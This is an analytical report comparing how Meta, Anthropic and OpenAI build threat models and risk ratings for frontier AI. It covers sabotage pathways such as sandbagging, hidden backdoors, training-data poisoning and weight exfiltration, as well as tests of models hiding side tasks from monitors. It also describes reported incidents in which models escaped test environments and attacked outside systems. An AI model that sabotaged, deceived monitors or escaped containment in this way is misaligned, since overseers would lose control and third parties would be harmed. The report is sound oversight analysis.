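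Muse Spark solved 19 of Irregular's 27 "atomic" challenges, each of which tests a single skill, and Meta acknowledged in April that reliable performance on individual stages could help attackers who handle the rest themselves. Version 2 includes a suitable test, which is whether a model can automate any step that Meta's threat modelling has identified as a bottleneck for attackers. But the framework doesn't list those bottlenecks, so a reader can't tell whether the 19 solved challenges included one. Irregular also keeps its challenges private, so outsiders can't check whether the simulated networks have the defences that Cyber 1 assumes.

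Other tests have weaker links to a scenario. For Cyber 3, Meta had the model try to talk a sceptical simulated victim into an action such as clicking a link, across 852 scenarios. Meta concedes that this kind of persuasion isn't the most direct limit on fraud today, and says it included the test because it had no other test of multi-turn social engineering. The framework calls for tests of the largest bottlenecks, so a low score on this one is weak evidence about Cyber 3. Meta also measures how often the model writes code with known security flaws. That is worth knowing, but it isn't part of any of the three cyber scenarios and shouldn't count towards a rating based on them.

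Tracing a harm scenario to a release decision sometimes requires more than one report. For Muse Spark Contemplating, a variant in which several agents work on a problem together, Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* covers only the tests that the company thought most relevant to the model's stronger reasoning. The rating also relies on mitigations carried over from the original model, and readers need the April report to check those.

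### From test scores to the release of Muse Spark 1.1

Meta tested a version of Muse Spark 1.1 without refusal training to measure what it could do with its safeguards off. It scored 97% on Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, which is above the 75% threshold that triggers harder tests. On CyScenarioBench, it gained a foothold in six of the ten networks, up from three for its predecessor, and reached lateral movement in four, up from none. It completed one attack, succeeding in one of 20 attempts.

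A reader can't tell from the published result whether that single success meets the threshold for High, even though the threshold includes a number. A random ten of the 20 attempts would include the successful one half the time, so the pass@10 for that attack is 50%. Meta doesn't say how high a pass@10 has to be, or whether the successful run set off an alarm. The framework also requires "reliable and consistent success", and one success in 20 attempts is neither reliable nor consistent.

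Meta resolved the doubt cautiously and treated the unmitigated model as High, but didn't explain which result or scenario led to that rating. The evidence could have come from Cyber 2, which concerns finding and exploiting unknown software flaws, since the model also produced working exploits for five of 869 known vulnerabilities within two hours each. In the summary, Meta says the model "demonstrated" capabilities that could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, while elsewhere it says only that it couldn't rule this out. The decision was the same either way, but the basis for it matters when Meta judges the next model.

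A model rated High needs mitigations that bring the risk down to moderate. Meta reports that attackers got harmful answers 2.8% of the time on one test of cyber misuse and 3.9% on another that covered catastrophic requests. Those rates are far below the ones it measured for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The framework's example of a sufficient standard for biology is that a model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a set of dangerous requests, and at least 40% under a standard range of attacks. For cybersecurity, Meta promises only that the model will refuse "consistently", and it accepts that universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many requests, remain an open problem. Meta has further defences, including monitoring for persistent misuse, but keeps the details secret to avoid weakening them. Readers therefore have to take Meta's word that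 the remaining risk is moderate. The report's section on governance doesn't include the name of the person who approved the release or the reasons for the approval.

A later incident exposed a different gap in the framework. In August 2026 the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote about a Meta model that had reached the internet during testing and attacked a live third-party system without being directed to. The closest scenario in Meta's framework is losing the ability to contain an AI system. That scenario had no test or threshold of its own because in April Meta had listed it among the dangers that needed more research before it could test for them. The attack also happened before any decision to release the model, and most of the framework's safeguards apply at that decision.

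## How Anthropic's risk reports record assumptions, evidence and uncertainty

Anthropic publishes long risk reports in which it argues for its ratings step by step, whereas Meta published little of the reasoning behind its rating for Muse Spark 1.1. The first of Anthropic's reports was a trial run, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assessed whether the company's models of summer 2025 might contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. In this threat model, an AI uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research.

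Anthropic published two more reports in February 2026. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* assessed Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. Its *Risk Report* (2026) covered the whole company and repeated the sabotage argument under the same headings. In April, its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assessed a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. A 186-page company-wide report followed in August.

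| Published | Main models | Shape of the argument | Rating for sabotage or misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Three claims, nine pathways to harm | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Four claims, eight pathways | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Separate cases on attempts and on their success, six pathways | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
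| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and an internal "Model 2" | Eight claims, eight pathways | Low |

### The common structure

Unlike a system card, the company-wide report covers every model that Anthropic runs, including those it uses only internally, along with its safeguards and security. Anthropic expects to publish one every three to six months. Its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), contains the rules for these reports, with separate headings for their contents, procedures, redactions and external review.

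The February report has a section for each of four threat models: sabotage, automated research, and two kinds of chemical and biological weapons production. Each section follows roughly the same order. Anthropic states the threat model, names the AI models it will consider, and describes what they can do and how they behave. It then lists the mitigations, gives an overall rating, and explains how it will keep watching the risk. The section ends with a comparison with what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do.

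Anthropic aims to assess both the marginal and the absolute level of overall risk. Marginal risk is the risk its systems add to that from other developers' systems. Absolute risk is the risk the world would face if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. Stating the absolute risk avoids the weakness in Meta's "uniquely enable" test, because a competitor's equally dangerous model doesn't reduce the absolute risk.

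The sections vary a lot in depth. The February report spends about 45 pages on sabotage but only five on automated research, and METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the automated research section didn't adequately support its conclusion. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI welcomed the reports as a gain in transparency but noted that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

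### The sabotage threat model

In the February version, an AI that writes much of an organisation's important code might manipulate decisions or plant security flaws. It might do so because it persistently pursues dangerous goals, pursues them only in certain situations, or makes an innocent mistake when the stakes are high.

Anthropic breaks this into eight pathways:

1. The AI quietly puts less effort into safety research in general, which is a form of "sandbagging" (deliberate underperformance).
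2. It sabotages particular safety projects.
3. It hides backdoors in code for future misaligned models to use.
4. It poisons the training data of future models.
5. It copies its own weights out of the company and operates independently.
6. It keeps an unauthorised copy of itself running inside the company.
7. It sabotages research at other AI developers.
8. It skews decisions in major governments.

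For each pathway, as METR (2026) summarises the method, Anthropic names the factors that reduce the risk and estimates how strong each one is.

Anthropic's threat model quantifies the size of the harm but not its likelihood. Anthropic prioritizes sabotage that could raise the probability of a global catastrophe by at least 50% relative to its baseline. The threat model doesn't give that baseline, so readers can't convert the 50% into an absolute figure. At one extreme, it describes serious sabotage as "very unlikely" if AI models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people closely reviewed everything they did. At the other, it describes sabotage as "highly plausible" if models did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight. Opus 4.6 was somewhere between these extremes, since Anthropic was already using it both with and without human operators, and Anthropic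 has to use the rest of its argument to establish where.

### The four claims

Anthropic first argues that any model it trains by its current methods in the near future is "relatively unlikely" to have dangerous coherent goals. A model with such goals would pursue them across many situations and try to avoid discovery. Earlier models had been widely used without warning signs, and Opus 4.6 closely resembled its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Anthropic also checked the tasks used in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. It had Opus 4.5 score each set of tasks from 0 to 100 for how likely the set was to encourage power-seeking or ambitions beyond the task. Opus 4.5 failed to assess a few sets, and none of the others scored above 18. Most models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned behaved inconsistently or soon admitted what they were doing.

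The score of 18 is less reliable than it looks because it is one AI model's opinion. Anthropic admits it has no crisp definition of a sufficiently "narrow" task, and it introduced the scores to try to quantify its researchers' intuition. The experiments with deliberately misaligned models mostly used weaker models, from Claude Haiku 3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4.

Claim 2 is the most empirical. Anthropic's alignment assessment found no evidence of dangerous coherent goals in Opus 4.6. The assessment combined simulated scenarios, studies of the model's internal workings, monitoring of early use inside and outside the company, and tests by outsiders.

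A model that was good at hiding its goals would pass the same assessment, so Anthropic needs a third claim, that Opus 4.6 is "very unlikely" to be capable of hiding such goals. The pilot report supports this kind of claim about Opus 4 with three tests of the model's ability to deceive (Anthropic, 2025).

- **A secret side task.** In SHADE-Arena, the model has to do an ordinary job and a harmful one at the same time without getting caught. When Opus 4 reasoned in writing before it acted, it couldn't stop itself from mentioning the harmful task.
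- **Deliberately poor research.** The model has to underperform at machine-learning research without alerting a weaker AI monitor. Opus 4 did about as well as an earlier model, Sonnet 3.7. Usually it either sabotaged the work obviously enough for the monitor to catch it or did the work adequately.
- **Rare sabotage.** The model has to act rarely enough to escape spot checks, but often enough to succeed at least once. Opus 4 did extremely badly in the conditions most like real use. It was somewhat competent when it could easily tell which of its actions someone was checking.

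Anthropic wasn't highly confident that these tests showed Opus 4's full ability, and thought better prompts might noticeably improve its scores. It also disclosed that training had probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its written reasoning. That weakens the first test in particular, because reading a model's reasoning is less likely to catch it if it has learned to leave such information out.

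Claim 4, which supports the safeguards, is that Opus 4.6 has limited ability to reason without leaving a readable trace and to carry out complex long-term plans. Anthropic says these limits make it "very difficult" for the model to do anything ambitious and harmful while monitoring is in place.

Anthropic doesn't think any of the first three claims is enough alone, but concludes from all three that the chance of dangerous coherent goals is "very low". It is less sure about context-dependent misalignment, in which a model has dangerous goals only in a narrow set of situations, because the tests might not include those situations.

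### What each claim rests on

Anthropic doesn't sort its evidence by kind, but most of it falls under three headings.

| Claim about Opus 4.6 | Measurement | Expert judgement | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Its training was unlikely to produce dangerous coherent goals | AI-generated scores for the practice tasks; observed rates of cheating in training | It is similar enough to Opus 4.5 for past experience to apply | Misaligned predecessors would have shown warning signs |
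| 2. The assessment found no such goals | Results from scenarios, monitoring and outside tests | The tests cover enough kinds of situation | The model didn't hide its goals |
| 3. It couldn't hide them | Tests of sabotage and of hidden messages in text | The tests resemble real use closely enough | The tests drew out its full ability |
| 4. It has limited ability to reason unseen and carry out long plans | Tests of reasoning and of long software tasks | These limits are enough to protect the safeguards | It didn't underperform on purpose |

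Anthropic gives arguments for the entries in the last column. It says, for example, that sandbagging would be hard to keep up during training that rewards good performance. The entries still count as assumptions because the results in the second column would look much the same if the entries were false.

The claims also depend on each other. If Opus 4.6 could hide its goals, the clean assessment in Claim 2 would offer little reassurance. Claim 1 would also lose much of its support if earlier models could hide their goals, because their good record is reassuring only if they couldn't. So the report contains fewer independent lines of evidence than a reader might infer from its headings.

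The rating stayed almost the same, but the balance between the claims behind it changed. The pilot report's first claim was that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, especially those requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work. It sometimes made mistakes in arithmetic with two-digit numbers and tried to receive payments at account numbers it had invented. By February, Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours. The argument could therefore rely less on incompetence and depended more on the model's goals and its ability to conceal them, which are both harder to measure than skill at arithmetic.

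In April, Anthropic gave less weight to the record of earlier models because Mythos Preview was a bigger step up than previous releases. It still relied on the earlier reports' finding that models up to Opus 4.6 had little ability to act covertly, so any error in that finding carried over into the new report. According to a post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, assessments of models at this level aren't critical because the models seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway, judging by expectations formed before the tests. On that view, the rating rests mainly on those expectations, so they are the part of the argument that most needs outside scrutiny.

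### Why misalignment risk rose to "low"

The August report covers the period up to 15 July 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating because of recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes these incidents. In three cases, Claude models without cyber safeguards gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a mistake in a third party's test environment left the models connected to the internet. In another, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access.

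The argument also became more formal. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi (2026), goes through it claim by claim in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic now defines misalignment risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that its safeguards fail to prevent. It splits this into harm from known misalignment, from unknown misalignment that shows up across many situations ("pervasive"), and from unknown misalignment that appears only in narrow contexts. For each kind:

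expected harm = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Claim 1 in this version is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose without leaving evidence. Claims 2 to 6 fill in the formula. Anthropic holds that:

- expected harm from known misalignment is low;
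- severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely;
- expected harm from the narrow kind is low, though Anthropic is less confident of this;
- safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from the known and narrow kinds, and "somewhat likely" to prevent it from the pervasive kind.

Claim 7 is that the eight pathways cover the relevant risks well enough. Claim 8 is that there is little risk from misalignment that someone causes deliberately, for instance by poisoning training data.

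Based on its claims about the eight pathways, Anthropic would have rated the risk they cover as very low, but it settled on "only low due to increased uncertainty". Mowshowitz agrees with the final rating, but points out that Claim 8 would have required a low rating anyway, because the total risk can't be lower than any of its parts. Better tests could reduce the uncertainty, whereas the risk of deliberate tampering depends more on security, so a reader who sees only the rating can't tell which needs attention.

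Mowshowitz's best objection is to Anthropic's argument that a model would need several attempts to cause a catastrophe, so monitoring would probably catch at least one. He notes that in one evaluation, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back through its records. The fault was in an outside firm's test environment, so this isn't a direct test of how well Anthropic monitors everyday use. It still counts against the argument, because repeated attempts make detection more likely only where people or monitors are checking, and nobody was checking in this case.

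He also doubts that safeguards would do much against pervasive misalignment, because if it exists, it has already gone unnoticed and Anthropic must badly misunderstand its models. Anthropic words its claims cautiously enough to allow for some of this. His objection to Claim 7 is harder to answer. Anthropic listed eight pathways and then prepared for those eight, so success against them shows little about a pathway that nobody thought of. A fairer test would use pathways the company hadn't seen, such as those that Google DeepMind's external reviewers worked out for themselves.

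The February and August ratings measure slightly different things. From April onwards, Anthropic narrowed the threat model by excluding "honest mistakes", which the February version had included. It also replaced "catastrophic outcomes" with "significantly harmful outcomes", which seems broader. Because these changes have opposite effects on the threat model's scope, readers can't tell exactly how much of the move from "very low" to "low" reflects a change in the AI models.

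### Automated research and the loss of useful tests

The second threat model concerns AI that speeds up research so much that it upsets the balance of power within or between countries. If the AI also had dangerous goals of its own, it could cause a catastrophe. In February, Anthropic rated this risk "very low" because Opus 4.6 was far from able to fully automate this research. Anthropic already expected its tests to saturate, meaning that models would score too close to the maximum to be compared.

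By August, the most concrete tests no longer captured gains in ability, and Axios reports that Anthropic said this made it less confident in its conclusion. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) gives the new rating as "low". By then, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its products. The company believed that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not twice as fast as it would have been without AI, and concluded that its models hadn't reached the threshold.

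A low test score puts a rough upper limit on what a model can do, but a model that saturates the test with a near-perfect score could be slightly or far more capable than the test requires. Saturation left Anthropic without evidence of that upper limit just as knowing it became more important.

The remaining measures are not very consistent. On a test of how far models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, thezvi reports that Model 2 scored 62.8%, a large step up from 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. On a broader index of capabilities, however, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which he equates to about a month of progress. He suspects that the index understates Model 2's capabilities because Anthropic built the model for internal research, not general use.

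The comparison with a world without AI is also a matter of judgement, because nobody can rerun the same six months of research without Claude. Anthropic can ask its staff how much time they save, or time them on selected tasks with and without help, but neither method directly measures the speed of the whole company. The February conclusion rested partly on what models failed to do in tests, while the August conclusion depends more on what staff believe about their own progress.

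### A worked example with ranges

A verbal rating can leave out a lot of information, as an invented example shows. Suppose a team wants to estimate the probability that sabotage by an AI causes major harm in a given year. Three steps have to occur, and the team gives low, best and high estimates of each step's probability, assuming the earlier steps have occurred. The last two columns show the overall probability when one step is set to its low or high estimate and the others stay at their best estimates.

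| Step | Low | Best guess | High | Answer at low | Answer at high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model attempts serious sabotage | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Safeguards fail to stop it | 10% | 20% | 40% | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| The sabotage causes major harm | 1% | 5% | 25% | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

With the best guesses, the answer is:

0.01 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

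The range for the first step changes the result by a factor of 100, compared with 25 for the third step and 4 for the second. The team would therefore learn most from research into whether models attempt sabotage at all. Safeguards remain just as worthwhile, because halving the chance that they fail still halves the risk.

With all three steps at their lowest, the answer is 1 in a million, and with all three at their highest it is 1 in 100. Such extremes are unlikely if the errors in the three estimates are unrelated. In that case, if each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the 90% range for the product runs from about 1 in 180,000 to 1 in 550 (treating the estimates as log-normal, a bell curve on a scale of multiples). But the errors probably are related. If the team has underestimated how well a model hides its intentions, it is probably wrong about both the first and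 second steps. Errors in the claims that make up Anthropic's argument are related in the same way.

"Very low" could reasonably describe 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million, and some people would use it for 1 in 100. The label doesn't show which step is the weakest or how wide the range is. It can also hide changes in assessed risk. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview riskier than its earlier models, but both ratings began with "very low", and only the added comparison showed the difference. Even careful readers can confuse the labels. The ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the rating for automated research stayed at "low", although February's table has "very low". The mistake is understandable because, just below that table, Anthropic calls the risks "low" for all four threat models.

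The example also helps to explain the August rating. Suppose that after an incident the team still thinks 1% is the likeliest value for the first step, but now sees a one-in-ten chance that the true value is 10%. The average becomes:

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%

The expected risk has nearly doubled, though the most likely value hasn't changed. When a probability is this small, the true value can be much further above the estimate than below it, so greater uncertainty tends to raise the average. If risk means expected harm, some increase was correct, although Anthropic presented its move to "low" as an abundance of caution.

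### The case for verbal ratings

Anthropic avoided a single figure because the pilot team didn't think anyone understood the pathways well enough for its members to agree on a precise probability. If they had published 1 in 10,000 anyway, journalists and officials would have repeated the number without mentioning the disagreement behind it. The FDA refuses to estimate the likelihood of attacks on medical devices because of a similar worry. Describing risk in words also allows useful comparisons, since a team can agree that one model is riskier than the last without agreeing on how risky either is.

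Murray and colleagues complain that vague forecasts are hard to prove wrong. The same is true of "very low", but a number for the overall risk wouldn't help much, because decades could pass without a catastrophe whether the annual risk was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000. The individual steps are easier to check. For example, a company could plant a hundred fake sabotage attempts in its own systems, predict how many its monitors would catch, and publish both the prediction and the result. In April, Anthropic reported that its checks on training tasks had found numerous problems and missed others, and that it hadn't quantified how well the checks worked. Anthropic could use a verbal rating for the overall risk and give ranges for the steps it can test. This would avoid false precision about catastrophes and still give outsiders some predictions to hold it to.

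## Who challenges and approves threat models inside OpenAI and Anthropic

Before a company publishes a risk rating such as "low", someone at the company has to accept the threat model and the evidence behind the rating. OpenAI gives much of this work to its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. Anthropic has a team of internal critics and has published at least one of their reviews. At both companies, the chief executive makes the final decision, alone or with others, unless the board steps in.

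### OpenAI's five tests for tracking a risk

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's main safety framework. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, covers three "Tracked Categories": biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tracks a category only if the risk passes five tests, which it based partly on Meta's framework:

- **Plausible.** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the AI to severe harm.
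- **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or borrow tests of the abilities that closely track that harm.
- **Severe.** At least one plausible threat model in the category ends with thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or with economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new.** Nobody could cause the harm at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker using tools that predate frontier AI. OpenAI gives 2021 as an example of the baseline.
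- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** Victims feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to stop it once it has begun.

The supplier fraud described earlier would pass the first two tests but fail on severity, because even the invented total of $42 million a year is thousands of times too small. It would probably also fail on novelty, since fraudsters committed this kind of fraud without AI.

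If a capability doesn't meet one of OpenAI's criteria but still worries the company, OpenAI can make it a "Research Category". OpenAI keeps working on the threat model but doesn't set High and Critical thresholds. In 2025 these categories included sandbagging, undermining safeguards, and "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objects that the framework covers only specific, measurable dangers that meet all of its criteria. The measurability requirement seems the hardest to defend, because a danger is no smaller when nobody has a good test for it. OpenAI's best reply is that a threshold nobody can measure can't trigger anything, and that the research list keeps track of such dangers. That reply works only if the research list leads to precautions before those dangers can be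 measured.

He also disputes the last test, using the example of persuasion, which OpenAI moved out of the framework in 2025. He points out that a sufficiently persuasive AI could convince people that it wasn't persuasive. People can reverse a harm only if they notice it, so a harm that looks reversible may not be.

### From threat model to release at OpenAI

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Staff write a threat model for each Tracked Category and set capability thresholds from it. The Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat model.
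2. Before a release, staff run automated tests. They have already chosen the scores that would suggest the model has reached a threshold. They send the results to the group in a Capabilities Report.
3. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it isn't sure, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study by outsiders.
4. For a model that has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It matches each route to harm with the safeguards against it, and covers how well they work and how much risk remains.
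5. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or proposes different safeguards or conditions.
6. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision and can accept any remaining risk.
7. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports. The board can reverse it.

A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical needs them during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

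The group has authority over the threat models but only advises on releases. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and can act without the group. OpenAI also asks the group to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", although its job may require it to disrupt a launch.

The board seems to be less directly informed than it was under the framework's first version. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* quotes the 2023 text, under which the group's reports went to leadership and the board at the same time. Version 2 gives the board committee "visibility into processes" and the right to ask for more. Directors may therefore have to ask before they learn that the group and the chief executive disagreed.

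*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, 2025) takes a harsher view. The chief executive's power to accept any remaining risk supports that view, though the board's power to overrule him is a real check. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the clearer structure of version 2 but criticizes its standard for safeguards. OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" risk but mostly doesn't specify how sure it has to be that the safeguards work, so a committee can approve almost anything.

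### Anthropic's internal critics and its Trust

Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team looks for flaws in the company's own safety work. Anthropic published the team's review of the company's 2025 pilot sabotage report alongside the report. A reader quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* was struck by how critical the review was. OpenAI promises to publish the reasoning behind its release decisions, but does not promise to publish criticism from its own staff.

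Anthropic's August 2026 risk report also includes an official review by Claude. According to thezvi, the review raised the worry that people who know what a test will measure tend to manage their work towards it. Having Claude review the report is an easy way to find weak arguments, but the review can't count as independent because the report is partly about whether Claude models hide things.

Under version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each risk report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it if marginal risk played a major role in a decision to go ahead. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. Their approval and the board's are therefore required when Anthropic relies heavily on the most tempting argument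 for taking a risk, which is that competitors are already taking it. But somebody still has to judge whether the argument played a "major role", and thezvi would rather require all four approvals for any substantial increase in capability.

The Trust can also request an external review of a risk report. It had not done so for the August report, even though Anthropic had just raised its misalignment rating to "low". That looks like a missed opportunity, because people who don't run the company would have been the ones deciding to seek outside scrutiny.

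| | OpenAI (2025 framework) | Anthropic (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Internal challenge | Safety Advisory Group | Stress-Testing Team |
| Sign-off | The group approves threat models; the chief executive decides on releases | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Role of the board | Can review and reverse decisions | Must approve, with the Trust, if marginal risk played a major role |
| Outside opinion | The group may ask for it | The Trust may request it; the policy requires it in some circumstances |
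| What staff can read | A summary on request, with limits for highly sensitive details | The unredacted report, reportedly for at least 200 employees (unconfirmed) |

Having 200 readers could be valuable. If each had an independent 1% chance of spotting a particular gap, there would be an 87% chance that at least one of them found it. The real figure would be lower because colleagues share blind spots. A reader who finds a gap also has to speak up, and the people who approve the report have to take notice.

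OpenAI's reports feed directly into release decisions, whereas Anthropic's main risk report follows its own schedule. Anthropic updates the analysis when it releases a significant new model, but the report doesn't block launches. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, sees this as an advantage because the writers can be more candid when an unwelcome conclusion won't automatically stop a launch. He is probably right about the candour, but the drawback is that critics can get their conclusions into the report without changing what the company does.

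### Did the approved threat models cover testing?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents ran on an unreleased model, so OpenAI hadn't yet reached the point where it usually decides whether to release a model.

OpenAI had foreseen part of this danger. In the cybersecurity section of the 2025 framework, it warned that a model able to bypass sandboxing (the isolation of a program from other systems) or monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track and mitigate every other risk. The framework's examples of safeguards included tests of whether a model could defeat weaker versions of OpenAI's security controls.

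The duties attached to this danger mostly began at deployment, though. OpenAI required safeguards against misalignment before the "large-scale internal deployment" of a model with High cyber capability. Its rules covered a model still in development only if the company's forecasts and threat models suggested that the model might pose a severe risk. This is circular, because the company had to predict the model's capability before running the tests meant to measure it.

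OpenAI got that prediction wrong. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wasn't monitoring the model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European rules, had a similar gap. It defined loss of control to include a model evading its developer's controls, but it covered externally deployed models, and internal ones only "in some cases". Its risk levels for loss of control were still exploratory, except those for self-improvement.

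OpenAI's published frameworks named the danger but didn't treat a test as a place where it could cause harm. The frameworks leave out the full threat models that the Safety Advisory Group approved, one of which may have included a scenario about testing. If so, that scenario wasn't enough to get monitoring switched on.

OpenAI says that losing containment weakens its defences against all the larger harms. It could still fairly argue that its framework was never meant to prevent a break-in at one company, because the harm was far below the threshold of thousands of casualties. But under a threat model that counts only the final damage, such an escape will be classed as minor until a more capable model does the same thing.

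Anthropic might have struggled to classify the incident too, because its misalignment threat model excludes honest mistakes. thezvi accepts that the break-in might count as intentional, but argues that most of what went wrong at OpenAI, including the corruption of the training process, was incidental. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) described a wider version of the problem in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), writing that risks now emerge earlier, during development, and that progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage them.

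### What OpenAI changed by November

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). In both accounts, separate leaders now handle areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Each Tracked Category therefore has a clear owner, but it is less clear who would notice a danger that falls between categories, such as harm during testing.

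In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as models improve. The company had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. It now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and wanted an approach that went beyond its current framework. Constantin adds that OpenAI made a new monitoring system, which requires about 20% extra computing, mandatory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. Monitoring these runs no longer depends on someone correctly guessing that a particular model is dangerous.

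In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. But on 1 September, two weeks after OpenAI announced the rewrite, its *Path to Astra* named Astra as the company's first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI appears to have made that judgement under the old version of the framework.

At the end of September, OpenAI proposed a larger change in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of structured argument that Google DeepMind gave its external reviewers. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

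By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process the company had introduced. A model now has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI also evaluates whether the combined protections are sufficient at each stage, including during training. This is an improvement because the company now has to consider what could go wrong before staff start using a model.

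The role of the Safety Advisory Group is less certain. Under the 2025 procedure, the group received a Capabilities Report for every covered model. OpenAI now says its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the board committee. This leaves open whether the group has to see every stage review, which matters a lot if the people who write a safety case also judge it. When thezvi reviewed Anthropic's policy, he objected that a company can always produce a safety case that convinces itself if it wants to badly enough, and this objection applies equally to OpenAI.

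### How far insiders can go

Internal challengers can intervene while the work is still going on, an advantage that outsiders can't easily match. Kumari points out in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that in-house testing lets a developer find weaknesses during training and fix them before release. Before the July tests, it would have been useful to ask whether anyone was monitoring the model, but only someone who knew that the test was happening and how OpenAI had set it up could have asked.

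The company also employs these people, decides who sits on the committee and sets the launch date. A reviewer who gets a 100-page argument two days before a release can object only to the parts he has time to read. If his objection delays the launch, his colleagues lose money and prestige, and he has to keep working with them. Even if nobody suppresses criticism, people can learn which objections are worth raising.

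OpenAI has accepted some costly delays for safety reasons. The Chinese news site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that after another model got around network restrictions in September, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. However, the two training pauses followed incidents, so they are weak evidence that internal critics can stop something before it goes wrong. Critics may do this regularly, but outsiders would rarely hear about it, so it is hard to say how well internal challenge works.

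Some disagreements reach the public through the press. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays an Axios report that employees at both companies feared their most advanced internal models could become too capable to release safely. Some researchers questioned whether to keep training more capable models before safety methods improve. The article doesn't show how many people hold these views, which threat model they dispute or how their managers replied.

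Several public bodies want more outside checking. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists independent verification, controls on training and internal deployment, and protection for whistleblowers among the gaps in current rules. California's recommendations, issued the same day, include independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Outside testers would still benefit from knowing which risks had already worried insiders.

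### What a record of dissent would add

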